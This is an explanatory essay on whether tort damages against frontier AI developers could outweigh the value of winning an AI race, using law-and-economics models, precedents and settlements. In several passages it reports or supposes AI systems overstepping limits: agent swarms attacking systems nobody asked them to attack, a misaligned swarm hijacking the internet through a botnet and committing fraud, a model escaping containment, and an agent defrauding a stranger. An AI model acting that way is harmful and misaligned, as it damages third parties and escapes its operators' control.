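# Comparing plausible damage awards with the market value of winning a frontier AI race

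## What is being compared, and the law and economics behind it

Tort law lets people who suffer injury or loss sue whoever wrongfully caused it. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges build up case by case and legislatures sometimes amend. It already covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If one of their models helps a criminal disable a hospital network, or escapes a test environment and damages other people's computers, the victims can sue the developer for compensation.

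The prospect of paying damages may also change how a developer acts before any harm occurs. Frontier developers are racing one another, and being careful takes time and money. The threat of damages makes a developer more careful only if it outweighs what the developer expects to gain from being less careful.

### How a court makes a developer pay

The usual route to damages is negligence. Companies, like everyone else, owe reasonable care to people they foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, and a company that falls short must pay for the resulting harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers test a powerful model by having it write a sophisticated computer worm, which gets past the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. A jury would have to decide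 whether a reasonably careful company would have contained the worm better, and would give weight to safety statutes and normal industry practice.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. US courts apply this rule mainly to a few activities they class as abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and they seldom add to the list. The rule also covers some product defects, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Negligence is therefore the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause.

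Under either rule the victim has to prove causation, which can be hard. If a thief uses an AI model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. In a negligence case the victim must also show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. And where a criminal misused the model, courts tend not to hold the developer liable if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and his co-authors doubt that this defence will always work, since many AI companies openly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible.

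A developer that loses a tort suit owes compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. The court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct that shows an evil motive or reckless indifference to the rights of others.

### Harm to others as the firm's own cost

Economists treat these rules as a way of putting a price on risk. Suppose, as in the teaching essay *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, that sparks from a chimney have a 1% chance of starting a fire that would do $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is $100. A device that catches the sparks costs $80, so a homeowner whose own roof is at risk buys one. If the wind carries the sparks to the neighbour's roof instead, the homeowner gains nothing from the device and doesn't buy it.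 If the law makes the homeowner pay for the neighbour's fire, the homeowner faces an expected liability of $100, which is the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it, and again has a reason to buy the device.

Judge Learned Hand put much the same arithmetic into negligence law in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a defendant who failed to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it was less than the probability of the accident times the loss.

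Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares how strict liability and negligence affect a firm's behavior. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm is as low as possible. A strictly liable firm pays both, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. Under negligence, a firm pays for the harm it causes only if its care falls short of the legal standard, so it meets the standard if courts set it correctly. But unlike strict liability, negligence leads the firm to do too much of the risky activity, because a firm that meets the standard doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen.

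All this assumes that victims always sue and that firms can always pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, dropped both assumptions. The firm then minimises

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

where x is its spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, q the chance that someone sues, h the harm and y the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of h and y. A firm with $1 billion therefore treats a $10 billion disaster as a $1 billion one, and economists call it judgment-proof: unable to pay the full damages, and so undeterred by the part it cannot pay. A low q has a similar effect. The teaching essay has a factory that does $10 of harm to each of 100 people downstream and could prevent it with a $750 filter. If only 60 of them can afford to sue, the factory expects to pay $600 and leaves the filter in the shop.

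### One choice at a time

Comparing the largest plausible award with the company's valuation is misleading. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion today, and would be worth $3 trillion if it led the race and $0.5 trillion if it did not. It risks an accident that would cause $100 billion of compensable harm. An award for that harm would be a thirtieth of the $3 trillion valuation, which makes liability look ineffective.

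A developer decides whether to run another test or hold a release back for a month, not whether to take $3 trillion or a $100 billion bill. If it fails to lead, it loses the value gap, here $2.5 trillion, but one more test puts only a small fraction of that at risk. Suppose the test lowers the chance of leading by 0.02 percentage points, an expected cost of $500 million. If it also lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point, and payment would be certain and immediate, it removes $1 billion of expected liability, so a developer that cares only about money runs it. Now suppose a long delay brings the same one-point improvement in safety but lowers the chance of leading by a full point. With the award and the prize unchanged, the delay has an expected cost of $25 billion, and the same developer releases on schedule.

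The teaching essay illustrates a related point with fireproof paint. One coat costs $30 and cuts the expected fire damage from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 but saves only the remaining $10. Someone who compares totals would buy both coats, because $60 of paint prevents $100 of expected damage, even though the second coat costs $20 more than it saves.

Leaving the race is the exception, because a developer that leaves gives up its whole chance of leading. If today's $1 trillion is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their odds, that chance is 20% and is worth $500 billion. So having to pay compensation for a $100 billion accident could not make the developer quit, even if the accident were certain.

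### The inequality

The general rule follows from writing down what the developer expects with and without the precaution and subtracting. It skips the precaution if

Δw × G > Δh × q × min(D, W) × e^(−rT)

The left side is the cost of care. Δw is how much the precaution reduces the chance of winning, and G is the value gap. If a precaution costs only money, its price replaces Δw × G.

The right side is the liability that care removes, which is Shavell's expression with a discount for time. Δh is the fall in the chance of harm (h is a probability here, whereas Shavell used it for the size of the harm). q is the chance that the developer has to pay if the harm happens, which accounts for causation, proof and anything else that can defeat a lawsuit. D is the damages and W is what the developer can pay. The last factor discounts a payment due in T years at a yearly rate of r. The break-even award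 is the value of D at which the two sides are equal.

Some figures of Ramakrishnan's show how much min(D, W) can matter. A developer with $5 billion of assets risks a $200 billion catastrophe. It can buy a basic safety regime for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million, and these bring the risk down from 2% to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Under strict liability with certain and prompt payment, each step up looks like this:

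| Step | Extra cost | Liability removed if the developer could pay in full | Liability removed with $5 billion of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| To basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| To advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| To comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

A developer that could pay in full would buy the comprehensive regime. This one stops at basic.

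The inequality fits strict liability best. Under negligence, a precaution can lower q as well as the chance of harm, because a developer that took it has a better defence. Suppose the invented developer can take a precaution that cuts its accident risk from 2% to 1% and would satisfy any jury. This would reduce its expected liability by $1 billion under strict liability, but by the full $2 billion under negligence, because it would no longer pay for the accidents that remain. The inequality also leaves out reputation. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity of a lawsuit more than the payout, and if that holds for AI, the right side is too small.

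The closest thing to a worked-out theory of the left side is Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which also models a marginal choice. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to put into research, and the key quantity is how far the cumulative hazard of catastrophe must fall before a lab will accept one more month of delay. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, which implies a threshold of 8.3%. Impatience and each lab's bearing only part of the hazard it adds together account for just 0.75%, so competition for the prize must account for the rest. These numbers follow from the assumed research share and do not measure real labs, but they suggest that Δw × G may be much larger than a developer's other reasons for hurrying.

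In the chimney example, the $80 device uses up $80 of real resources, so damages equal to the harm lead the homeowner to the right decision. Much of Δw × G is instead a transfer between developers, because when one developer's chance of leading falls, a rival's rises, and someone still collects the prize. A developer that expects to pay for every dollar of harm may therefore still skip a precaution that is well worth taking for society. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accordingly treats private liability and sharing the prize as complements.

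### How much weight liability can bear

Legal scholars disagree about how far to rely on tort law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give it an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation, with lawsuits filling the gap until it arrives and supporting it afterwards. They worry most about very large harms. A company can't pay more than it has, so damages give it no reason to guard against losses beyond its capitalisation, and judges are sometimes reluctant to impose enormous liability. The three also point out that a final judgment can take years or decades, and that the firms most convinced that their models are safe, rightly or wrongly, will be the keenest to release them.

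Three months later, the law professor Gabriel Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that the basic problem is that developers do not bear the risks they create for other people, and that liability addresses this directly. Regulators can make companies adopt known safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for a way. Weil concedes that existing law fails on uninsurable risks, where the harm would be so large that no insurer or defendant could pay for it. He proposes to address them with punitive damages after near misses, which are incidents that do little actual harm but reveal a risk of something much worse. To deal with slow courts and overconfident firms, he wants legislatures to set the rules in advance and make insurance compulsory.

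So the two sides are closer on the law as it stands than their titles suggest. Shavell's 1983 model helps show where they still disagree. Regulators in the model cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so they set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Firms know their own risks, but they have less incentive to reduce them because they may escape suit and cannot pay more than their assets. Regulation and liability work best together when this incentive is moderately weakened, but liability adds nothing to regulation when it is severely weakened. Weil is in effect betting that reform can raise q and make developers pay earlier, while they can still afford to. His opponents doubt that reform can do this for the worst cases, and under present law they have the stronger argument.

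Weil and Ramakrishnan have since had a second disagreement, over strict liability. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, notes that courts judging a driver's negligence ask whether the driver was drinking or speeding, but never whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to be as narrow with AI, checking whether the developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system at all. Ramakrishnan answers that the decision to sell a product can itself be negligent, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. All of them claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

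Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability may deter less than negligence when the potential damage is largest. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion of assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release at least improves its chances in front of a jury.

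Ramakrishnan no longer thinks either rule is enough. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law, reasoning that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and called regulation urgent. One of his reasons was that a developer facing a ruinous claim might speed up, hoping to earn enough to cover it before the judgment arrives.

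In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that winner-take-all races may distort developers' choices in ways that charging them for risk does not fully capture, and that strict rules in one country may push development to another. Nearly all his proposals address the damages developers would face. To address the value of winning, he suggests other tools, including antitrust exemptions and international coordination.

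## Estimating the damages a court would award

D in the inequality is the amount a court would order the developer to pay if the accident happened and the victims won. No court has yet ruled on a large AI accident, so the estimate has to start from the harm. This means listing the kinds of loss, removing those the law does not compensate, pricing the rest, and comparing the total with the largest sums companies have paid in other industries. Deciding which losses to remove needs the most care, because an accident can cost the public several times what its victims can recover.

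### Losses the law leaves out

Someone who suffers a physical injury can claim medical bills, lost earnings and compensation for pain. The owner of damaged property can claim repair costs and income lost while the property is out of use. But a firm can lose money even when its own people and property are unharmed, for example because a supplier has shut down. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the firm usually cannot recover it under negligence law.

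Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two classic cases. In *Robins Dry Dock* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company hiring the boat couldn't use it during repairs. Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that the dry dock owed that company nothing. In *Ultramares* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an inaccurate audit report that accountants had prepared. Judge Cardozo rejected the lender's claim because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. The usual defence of the rule is that financial losses spread widely. Closing one port costs shippers, factories, shops and their employees money, and without the rule a firm could owe all of them for a moment's carelessness.

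The same rule protects AI developers. Ramakrishnan imagines a user telling an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauding a stranger to do so. He thinks the developer should clearly pay if it was careless in training or releasing the agent, but under existing doctrine the developer owed the stranger no duty of care. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the markets. The trader owes nothing to people who buy shares on the parrot's advice, and the doctrine does not distinguish the two cases.

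His remedy is a new duty for AI developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person took them. He rejects anything broader, because even a duty not to enable fraud would expose a coding teacher to a lawsuit whenever a pupil turned to online crime. He also argues that developers have weak grounds for objecting, since many have promised governments to guard against this kind of behaviour. But the duty is still a proposal, so an estimate under present law should leave these losses out.

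Most emotional distress would also go uncompensated, because courts award negligence damages for it only in narrow circumstances, such as when the victim was in physical danger or saw a close relative killed. People frightened by a citywide blackout could not sue for the fright. Here too, Ramakrishnan wants a targeted exception rather than a general duty. A general duty might let users sue a developer for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to. Taxpayers also bear some of a disaster's cost, because courts in many states do not let governments recover the ordinary expense of police, fire and rescue services.

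### Contracts that cap the bill

If the victim is a customer, the contract may limit the claim further. In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The crash was an accident, but it caused the kind of losses a large attack would. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and said it would seek $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million (Fortune, 2024), which is under 2% of what Delta wanted. The contract also rules out "indirect, incidental, punitive, or consequential damages of any kind", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

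Delta sued in tort and faced a second version of the financial-loss rule, which stops a party to a contract from escaping its terms by calling a breach a tort. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Georgia state court rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her reasoning that two sophisticated companies could have written a different contract if they had wanted one. But KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that her 2025 ruling let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. Many states will not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so the cap may still fail. Whether Delta recovers closer to $10 million or $500 million depends largely on how bad a jury thinks CrowdStrike's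 conduct was.

The stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no damages cap applied to them. But a federal judge dismissed their class action because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state tort claims that would significantly affect airlines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. Estimating damages for any particular industry therefore requires checking for federal statutes of this kind.

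For a frontier developer, liability caps matter much more when a model harms the businesses that pay to use it than when it attacks third parties, such as a hospital that has never dealt with the developer.

### A cyberattack, loss by loss

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put a rough figure on an accident of the second kind. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", and that the scale would keep growing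 if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

That figure measures damage, and a court would award less. Suppose the hypothetical developer's accident is a rogue swarm that causes $300 billion of economic damage, divided as follows. All of these amounts are assumptions.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable in negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruined machines and erased data | $40 billion | Yes, if erased data counts as damaged property |
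| Income the owners lose during repairs | $60 billion | Yes, because it follows from the damage |
| Income lost by firms whose own systems still work | $150 billion | No |
| Emergency precautions by firms the swarm never reached | $30 billion | No |
| Money the agents obtain by fraud | $20 billion | No |

The financial-loss rule removes $200 billion, or two-thirds of the total. Suppose also that a fifth of the remaining losses fell on the developer's own customers, whose contracts cap its liability at trivial sums. That removes another $20 billion and leaves $80 billion of recoverable property damage, including the resulting lost income. A court would then order the developer to pay about 27 cents for each dollar of economic damage.

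The award depends more on how the losses are split between the rows than on their total. If the swarm mostly hijacked computers that supply chains depend on, the third row would grow and the award would shrink, even though the public had lost just as much. If it mostly wiped machines at random, the award would be larger.

The first row also depends on whether erased data counts as damaged property, which judges in insurance disputes have disagreed about. If a court hearing the swarm case ruled that it does not, only owners of physically ruined equipment could recover. If they had suffered a quarter of the $100 billion in the first two rows, the recoverable sum after contract caps would fall from $80 billion to $20 billion.

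Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would instead increase the award. Hacking and fraud are crimes when people commit them, so a developer that carelessly released the swarm would have owed a duty to the people it defrauded and to the owners of the systems it broke into, whether or not the law treats data as property. It is less clear that the duty would extend to firms whose own systems still worked. Those firms, whose losses make up half the total, are in the same position as the company that hired the steamboat.

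### The price of a death

An attack on hospitals, power grids or water systems would also kill people. When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. At that value, 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, or $13.2 million together to prevent one expected death.

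Courts value deaths differently from agencies. A typical state wrongful-death statute compensates the surviving family for lost income and support, and often for the loss of the person's company. Few states compensate for the dead person's own loss of life. The death of a retired person with no dependants may therefore bring very little in damages, though an agency would value it the same as any other.

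Most wrongful-death claims settle privately, so a typical payment is hard to measure. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks gives some guidance, because it paid families who gave up their right to sue and based its awards largely on lost earnings. It deducted life insurance and pensions. Awards for a death averaged a little over $2 million, or roughly $3.5 million in today's money, and ranged from $250,000 to about $7 million.

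Juries sometimes award much more. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) cites a 2025 Florida verdict of more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software. Punitive damages made up $200 million of that, and the remaining $43 million or so was Tesla's share of the $129 million the jury set as compensation for one death and one serious injury. The jury found Tesla a third responsible and the driver responsible for the rest, and Florida makes a defendant pay only its own share of compensation.

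Dividing fault this way could also reduce the damages an AI developer owes. If a criminal used the model to carry out the attack, a jury in a state with Florida's rule could place most of the blame on the criminal, who is unlikely to have billions of dollars. If a swarm acted on its own, the developer would have fewer people to share the blame with. Families are now suing OpenAI over suicides, and verdicts in those cases may eventually provide more direct evidence of what a frontier developer would have to pay for a death.

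### The invented developer's award

The example uses $10 million per death, well above the September 11 average and somewhat below the Department of Transportation's figure. If the accident kills 2,000 people, the deaths add $20 billion to the $80 billion of property damage:

2,000 × $10 million + $80 billion = $100 billion

In this scenario, the value assigned to each death affects the award less than whether erased data counts as property. Raising that value from $3.5 million to $13.2 million would increase the award from $87 billion to about $106 billion, while the treatment of erased data changes it by $60 billion. In a disaster that killed far more people, such as an engineered pandemic, the value per death would matter more. Damages for a million deaths would be $3.5 trillion at the lower value and $13.2 trillion at the higher one.

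Even with perfect enforcement, a $100 billion award would leave much of the harm uncompensated. The accident costs about $326 billion, counting $300 billion of economic damage and 2,000 deaths valued at the government's figure. The developer would pay less than a third of that. Even leaving the race aside, it could therefore skip a precaution worth up to three times as much to the public as the liability it removed.

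However, some of the excluded losses overstate the harm to society. When one factory closes for a week, its competitors may sell more, so part of its lost income is another firm's gain. Economists who defend the financial-loss rule often make this point, but it is weaker if the whole internet fails at once and the competitors are offline too.

### The largest payments on record

A forecast of $100 billion needs checking against what companies have actually paid. The largest examples come from oil, tobacco, medicines, cars and electricity.

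| Who paid, and for what | Agreed | Compensation and restoration | Fines, penalties and clean-up | Paid over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill | 2010 to 2016 | About $40 billion, including about $8 billion for natural resources | About $10 billion in penalties and $14 billion for clean-up | 2010 to the early 2030s |
| Tobacco companies, to 46 states | 1998 | $206 billion, mainly for the cost of treating smokers | None | The first 25 years, with payments continuing after that |
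| Three opioid distributors and Johnson & Johnson | 2021 to 2022 | Up to $26 billion, mostly to treat and prevent addiction | None | Up to 18 years |
| Volkswagen, for cheating US emissions tests | 2016 to 2017 | Up to $10 billion for car owners and $4.7 billion for pollution and clean vehicles | $4.3 billion | Mostly 2016 to 2018, but 10 years for clean vehicles |
| PG&E, for California wildfires from 2015 to 2018 | 2019 to 2020 | $25.5 billion | About $2 billion | Mostly 2020, the rest by 2022 |

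The figures are rounded and not adjusted for inflation. Most come from announced terms, which can differ from what the companies eventually paid. The BP compensation figure is the total of roughly $65 billion minus penalties and clean-up, so it includes some legal costs. The opioid row covers only the first national deal, and later ones with pharmacies and other manufacturers bring the total above $50 billion.

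An award of $100 billion would be about two and a half times BP's compensation bill and four times PG&E's. Only the tobacco settlement is larger, but several companies share its payments, which average about $8 billion a year, and they recovered much of the cost by raising cigarette prices. The settlement also dealt with decades of illness, whereas the hypothetical developer would be paying for one accident.

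The record may even overstate a plaintiff's chances, because several of these victims did not have to rely on ordinary negligence. The federal Oil Pollution Act let fishermen and hotels on the Gulf coast claim lost profits from BP even if the oil had not touched their own property, which the financial-loss rule normally forbids. California courts make utilities pay for property damage caused by their power lines, whether or not the utilities were careless. In the opioid cases, states and counties relied heavily on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with the health and safety of the community. No statute comparable to the Oil Pollution Act covers AI, so firms that a rogue swarm hurt only financially would find it harder to recover their losses than the hotels did.

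About $11 billion of PG&E's $25.5 billion in payments went to insurers, which had taken over their policyholders' right to sue after paying them. A developer therefore can't subtract the victims' insurance from its estimate of damages. But the insurers settled for little more than half of the roughly $20 billion they had claimed.

A $100 billion award is still possible. Compensatory damages depend on the size of the harm, and no single industrial accident has yet done hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to the property of third parties. But the hypothetical $100 billion award favors the case for liability. An estimate based on past cases might be $25 billion to $40 billion.

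### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Anthropic, a frontier developer, has already settled one very large lawsuit, though it concerned copyright, not a tort. Authors sued the company in 2024 over its use of pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on the authors' books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that Anthropic had infringed their rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". A trial to decide what it owed was set for December, but in August the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

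The settlement covers 482,460 works, so each one earns about $3,100 before legal fees and costs. Copyright law lets a court award a fixed sum per work without any proof of loss. The range runs from $200 for innocent infringement to $150,000 for wilful infringement, with an ordinary minimum of $750. Applied to the works in the settlement, these rates give very different bills:

| Rate per work | Total for 482,460 works |
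|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Other estimates at the time were much larger. Reuters wrote of potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that Anthropic itself spoke of more than $1 trillion. These estimates probably counted every pirated file, since 7 million books at $150,000 each come to $1.05 trillion. The class was much narrower, covering only books that had a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, and that appeared on an agreed list.

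Anthropic paid about 2% of the $72.4 billion maximum. Some authors objected that this was too little, but the court overruled them. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) explains that the authors had a strong case about the downloading but could have lost at trial and received nothing. It adds that a multibillion-dollar verdict would have carried its own risk, because courts have suggested that huge statutory awards to a large class may violate the defendant's right to due process.

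*Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by the authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, lists more ways the authors could have lost or won less. An appeal court could have broken up the class or reversed the ruling on fair use. A jury could have found the infringement innocent, and a judge could have cut a large verdict. The motion also cites an empirical study that found the most common award in copyright cases is $750 a work, a quarter of what the settlement pays. The maximum was never a realistic forecast, so the 2% does not mean that Anthropic had a 2% chance of losing. Anyone estimating D should be just as wary of multiplying the highest conceivable award by the largest conceivable number of victims.

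Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments, the last due by September 2027. Authors can still sue over its models' outputs and its future conduct. Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement, and some have brought their own suits. At the statutory maximum, damages for all 1,802 works would cost Anthropic another $270 million.

The settlement's share of the company's value depends heavily on the date. Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion on 2 September 2025, within weeks of the deal, which makes $1.5 billion about 0.8% of the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at that day's close according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but $1.3 trillion according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). Both used a share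 price of about $97, so they must have counted the shares differently. By 3 December the value was close to $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). On the 2026 figures, the settlement equals between 0.07% and 0.12% of the company's value.

The penalty looks trivial by those percentages, but it was large compared with what Anthropic saved by not buying the books. At an assumed price of $30 per legal copy, all 482,460 works would have cost about $14 million, around a hundredth of the settlement. Buying them would have been the better bargain unless piracy also saved very valuable time or Anthropic had thought the chance of being caught was very small.

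An accident would be harder to sue over than piracy. The authors who sued Anthropic did not have to prove that they had lost money, and the pirated files showed whose books Anthropic had taken. The victims of a rogue swarm would have to prove their losses and trace them to the developer's carelessness.

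## Adding punitive damages, and how far the law allows them

The hypothetical developer's $100 billion in damages is compensatory. Punitive damages would raise D, but most accidents would not lead to them, because the plaintiff usually has to show malice or recklessness, not just ordinary negligence.

Ramakrishnan cites a standard treatise under which conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk is enough for punitive damages. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, who wants to drop the requirement, described recklessness as very bad negligence, the kind where "even a normal unreasonable person wouldn't have done it". California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or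 managing agent of the company took part in the misconduct or approved it, so recklessness by an engineer alone is not enough.

Racing can produce this kind of evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so it could launch a model a day before a Google release. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health. If a jury believed the family, the hurry itself could justify punitive damages.

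Skipping a precaution can therefore increase the award as well as the chance of an accident. The invented developer's precaution cuts the accident risk from 2% to 1% and would satisfy any jury. Under negligence, it removes $2 billion of expected liability, or $4 billion if knowingly skipping it would count as reckless and double the award.

But the developer has to know about the risk. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's safety tests can help prove it took care, but can also prove it knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. He thinks this discourages testing more in AI than in industries where a regulator pushes companies to test. The threat of punitive damages may therefore make a developer address the risks it knows about, while giving it a reason not to test for others.

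### State caps

Many states also limit the amount. The table shows how the usual rules in six of them apply to a purely economic loss of $10 million.

| State | Usual limit on punitive damages | Maximum on a $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| California | No cap | Only the constitutional limit applies |
| New Jersey | Five times compensation | $50 million |
| Florida | Three times compensation | $30 million |
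| Texas | Twice the economic loss, plus up to $750,000 for other losses | $20 million |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Nebraska | Not available | Nothing |

Some caps have exceptions. Florida, for instance, lifts its cap for defendants who specifically intended the harm. A rogue swarm would probably hurt people in every state, and plaintiffs and defendants would dispute which state's law applied, so a developer based in California could not count on a cap.

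### What the Constitution allows

Even where a state sets no cap, the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution forbids grossly excessive awards. The Supreme Court has judged whether awards are grossly excessive mainly by the punitive ratio, which is punitive damages divided by compensatory damages.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages under review | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 | Upheld |
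| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | Struck down; the state court then allowed $50,000 |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | Struck down; the state court then allowed $9 million |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 | Sent back; the state court kept the full award |

TXO, an oil and gas company, used a worthless deed to try to cut the royalties it owed Alliance. Alliance lost only its legal costs of $19,000, but the scheme could have cost it millions. The lead opinion compared the punitive damages with that potential harm. It used a West Virginia court's example, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but a jury could still reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars.

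Three years later the Court was less tolerant. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it and hadn't told him. In his case, the Court told judges to weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar misconduct. The last comparison would currently favour an AI developer, because California's 2025 frontier AI law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would have attorneys general seek civil penalties, and large penalties would make a large punitive award easier to defend.

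In *State Farm*, an insurer refused to settle claims against a driver for the $50,000 his policy covered, lost at trial and at first left him to pay the rest. The Court wrote that few awards with a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages well above single digits would satisfy due process, and that a ratio of one might be the limit when the compensation is already substantial. It said higher ratios may be allowed when an especially egregious act causes only a small economic loss. It also held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an award that is otherwise excessive, so a plaintiff can't defend such an award by pointing to a developer's $3 trillion valuation.

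The last case began with the death of Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker in Oregon. His widow's lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to outsiders when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant for that harm. It added that "potential harm" in cases like *TXO* means potential harm to the plaintiff. The Oregon court later upheld the award, with its ratio of 97, on other grounds, but the rule about outsiders still stands. That rule matters a great deal for AI because nearly everyone a catastrophe would kill or ruin is an outsider to a lawsuit over a small accident.

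A ratio of one is the sensible planning figure for the invented developer's $100 billion accident. The Court imposed the same ratio under maritime law after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. With that ratio, D is $200 billion if the jury finds recklessness and $100 billion if it does not. Assuming a one-in-four chance of that finding, the average award is $125 billion. A ratio of nine would bring the total to $1 trillion, the developer's entire value today.

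### Dividing by the chance of paying

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed a different basis for punitive damages in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). A company that does harm H, and pays damages D with probability p, expects to pay p × D. For that to equal the harm,

p × D = H, so D = H / p

Compensatory damages already cover H, which leaves punitive damages of H × (1 − p) / p. If a company does $100,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of paying for it, total damages should be $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive.

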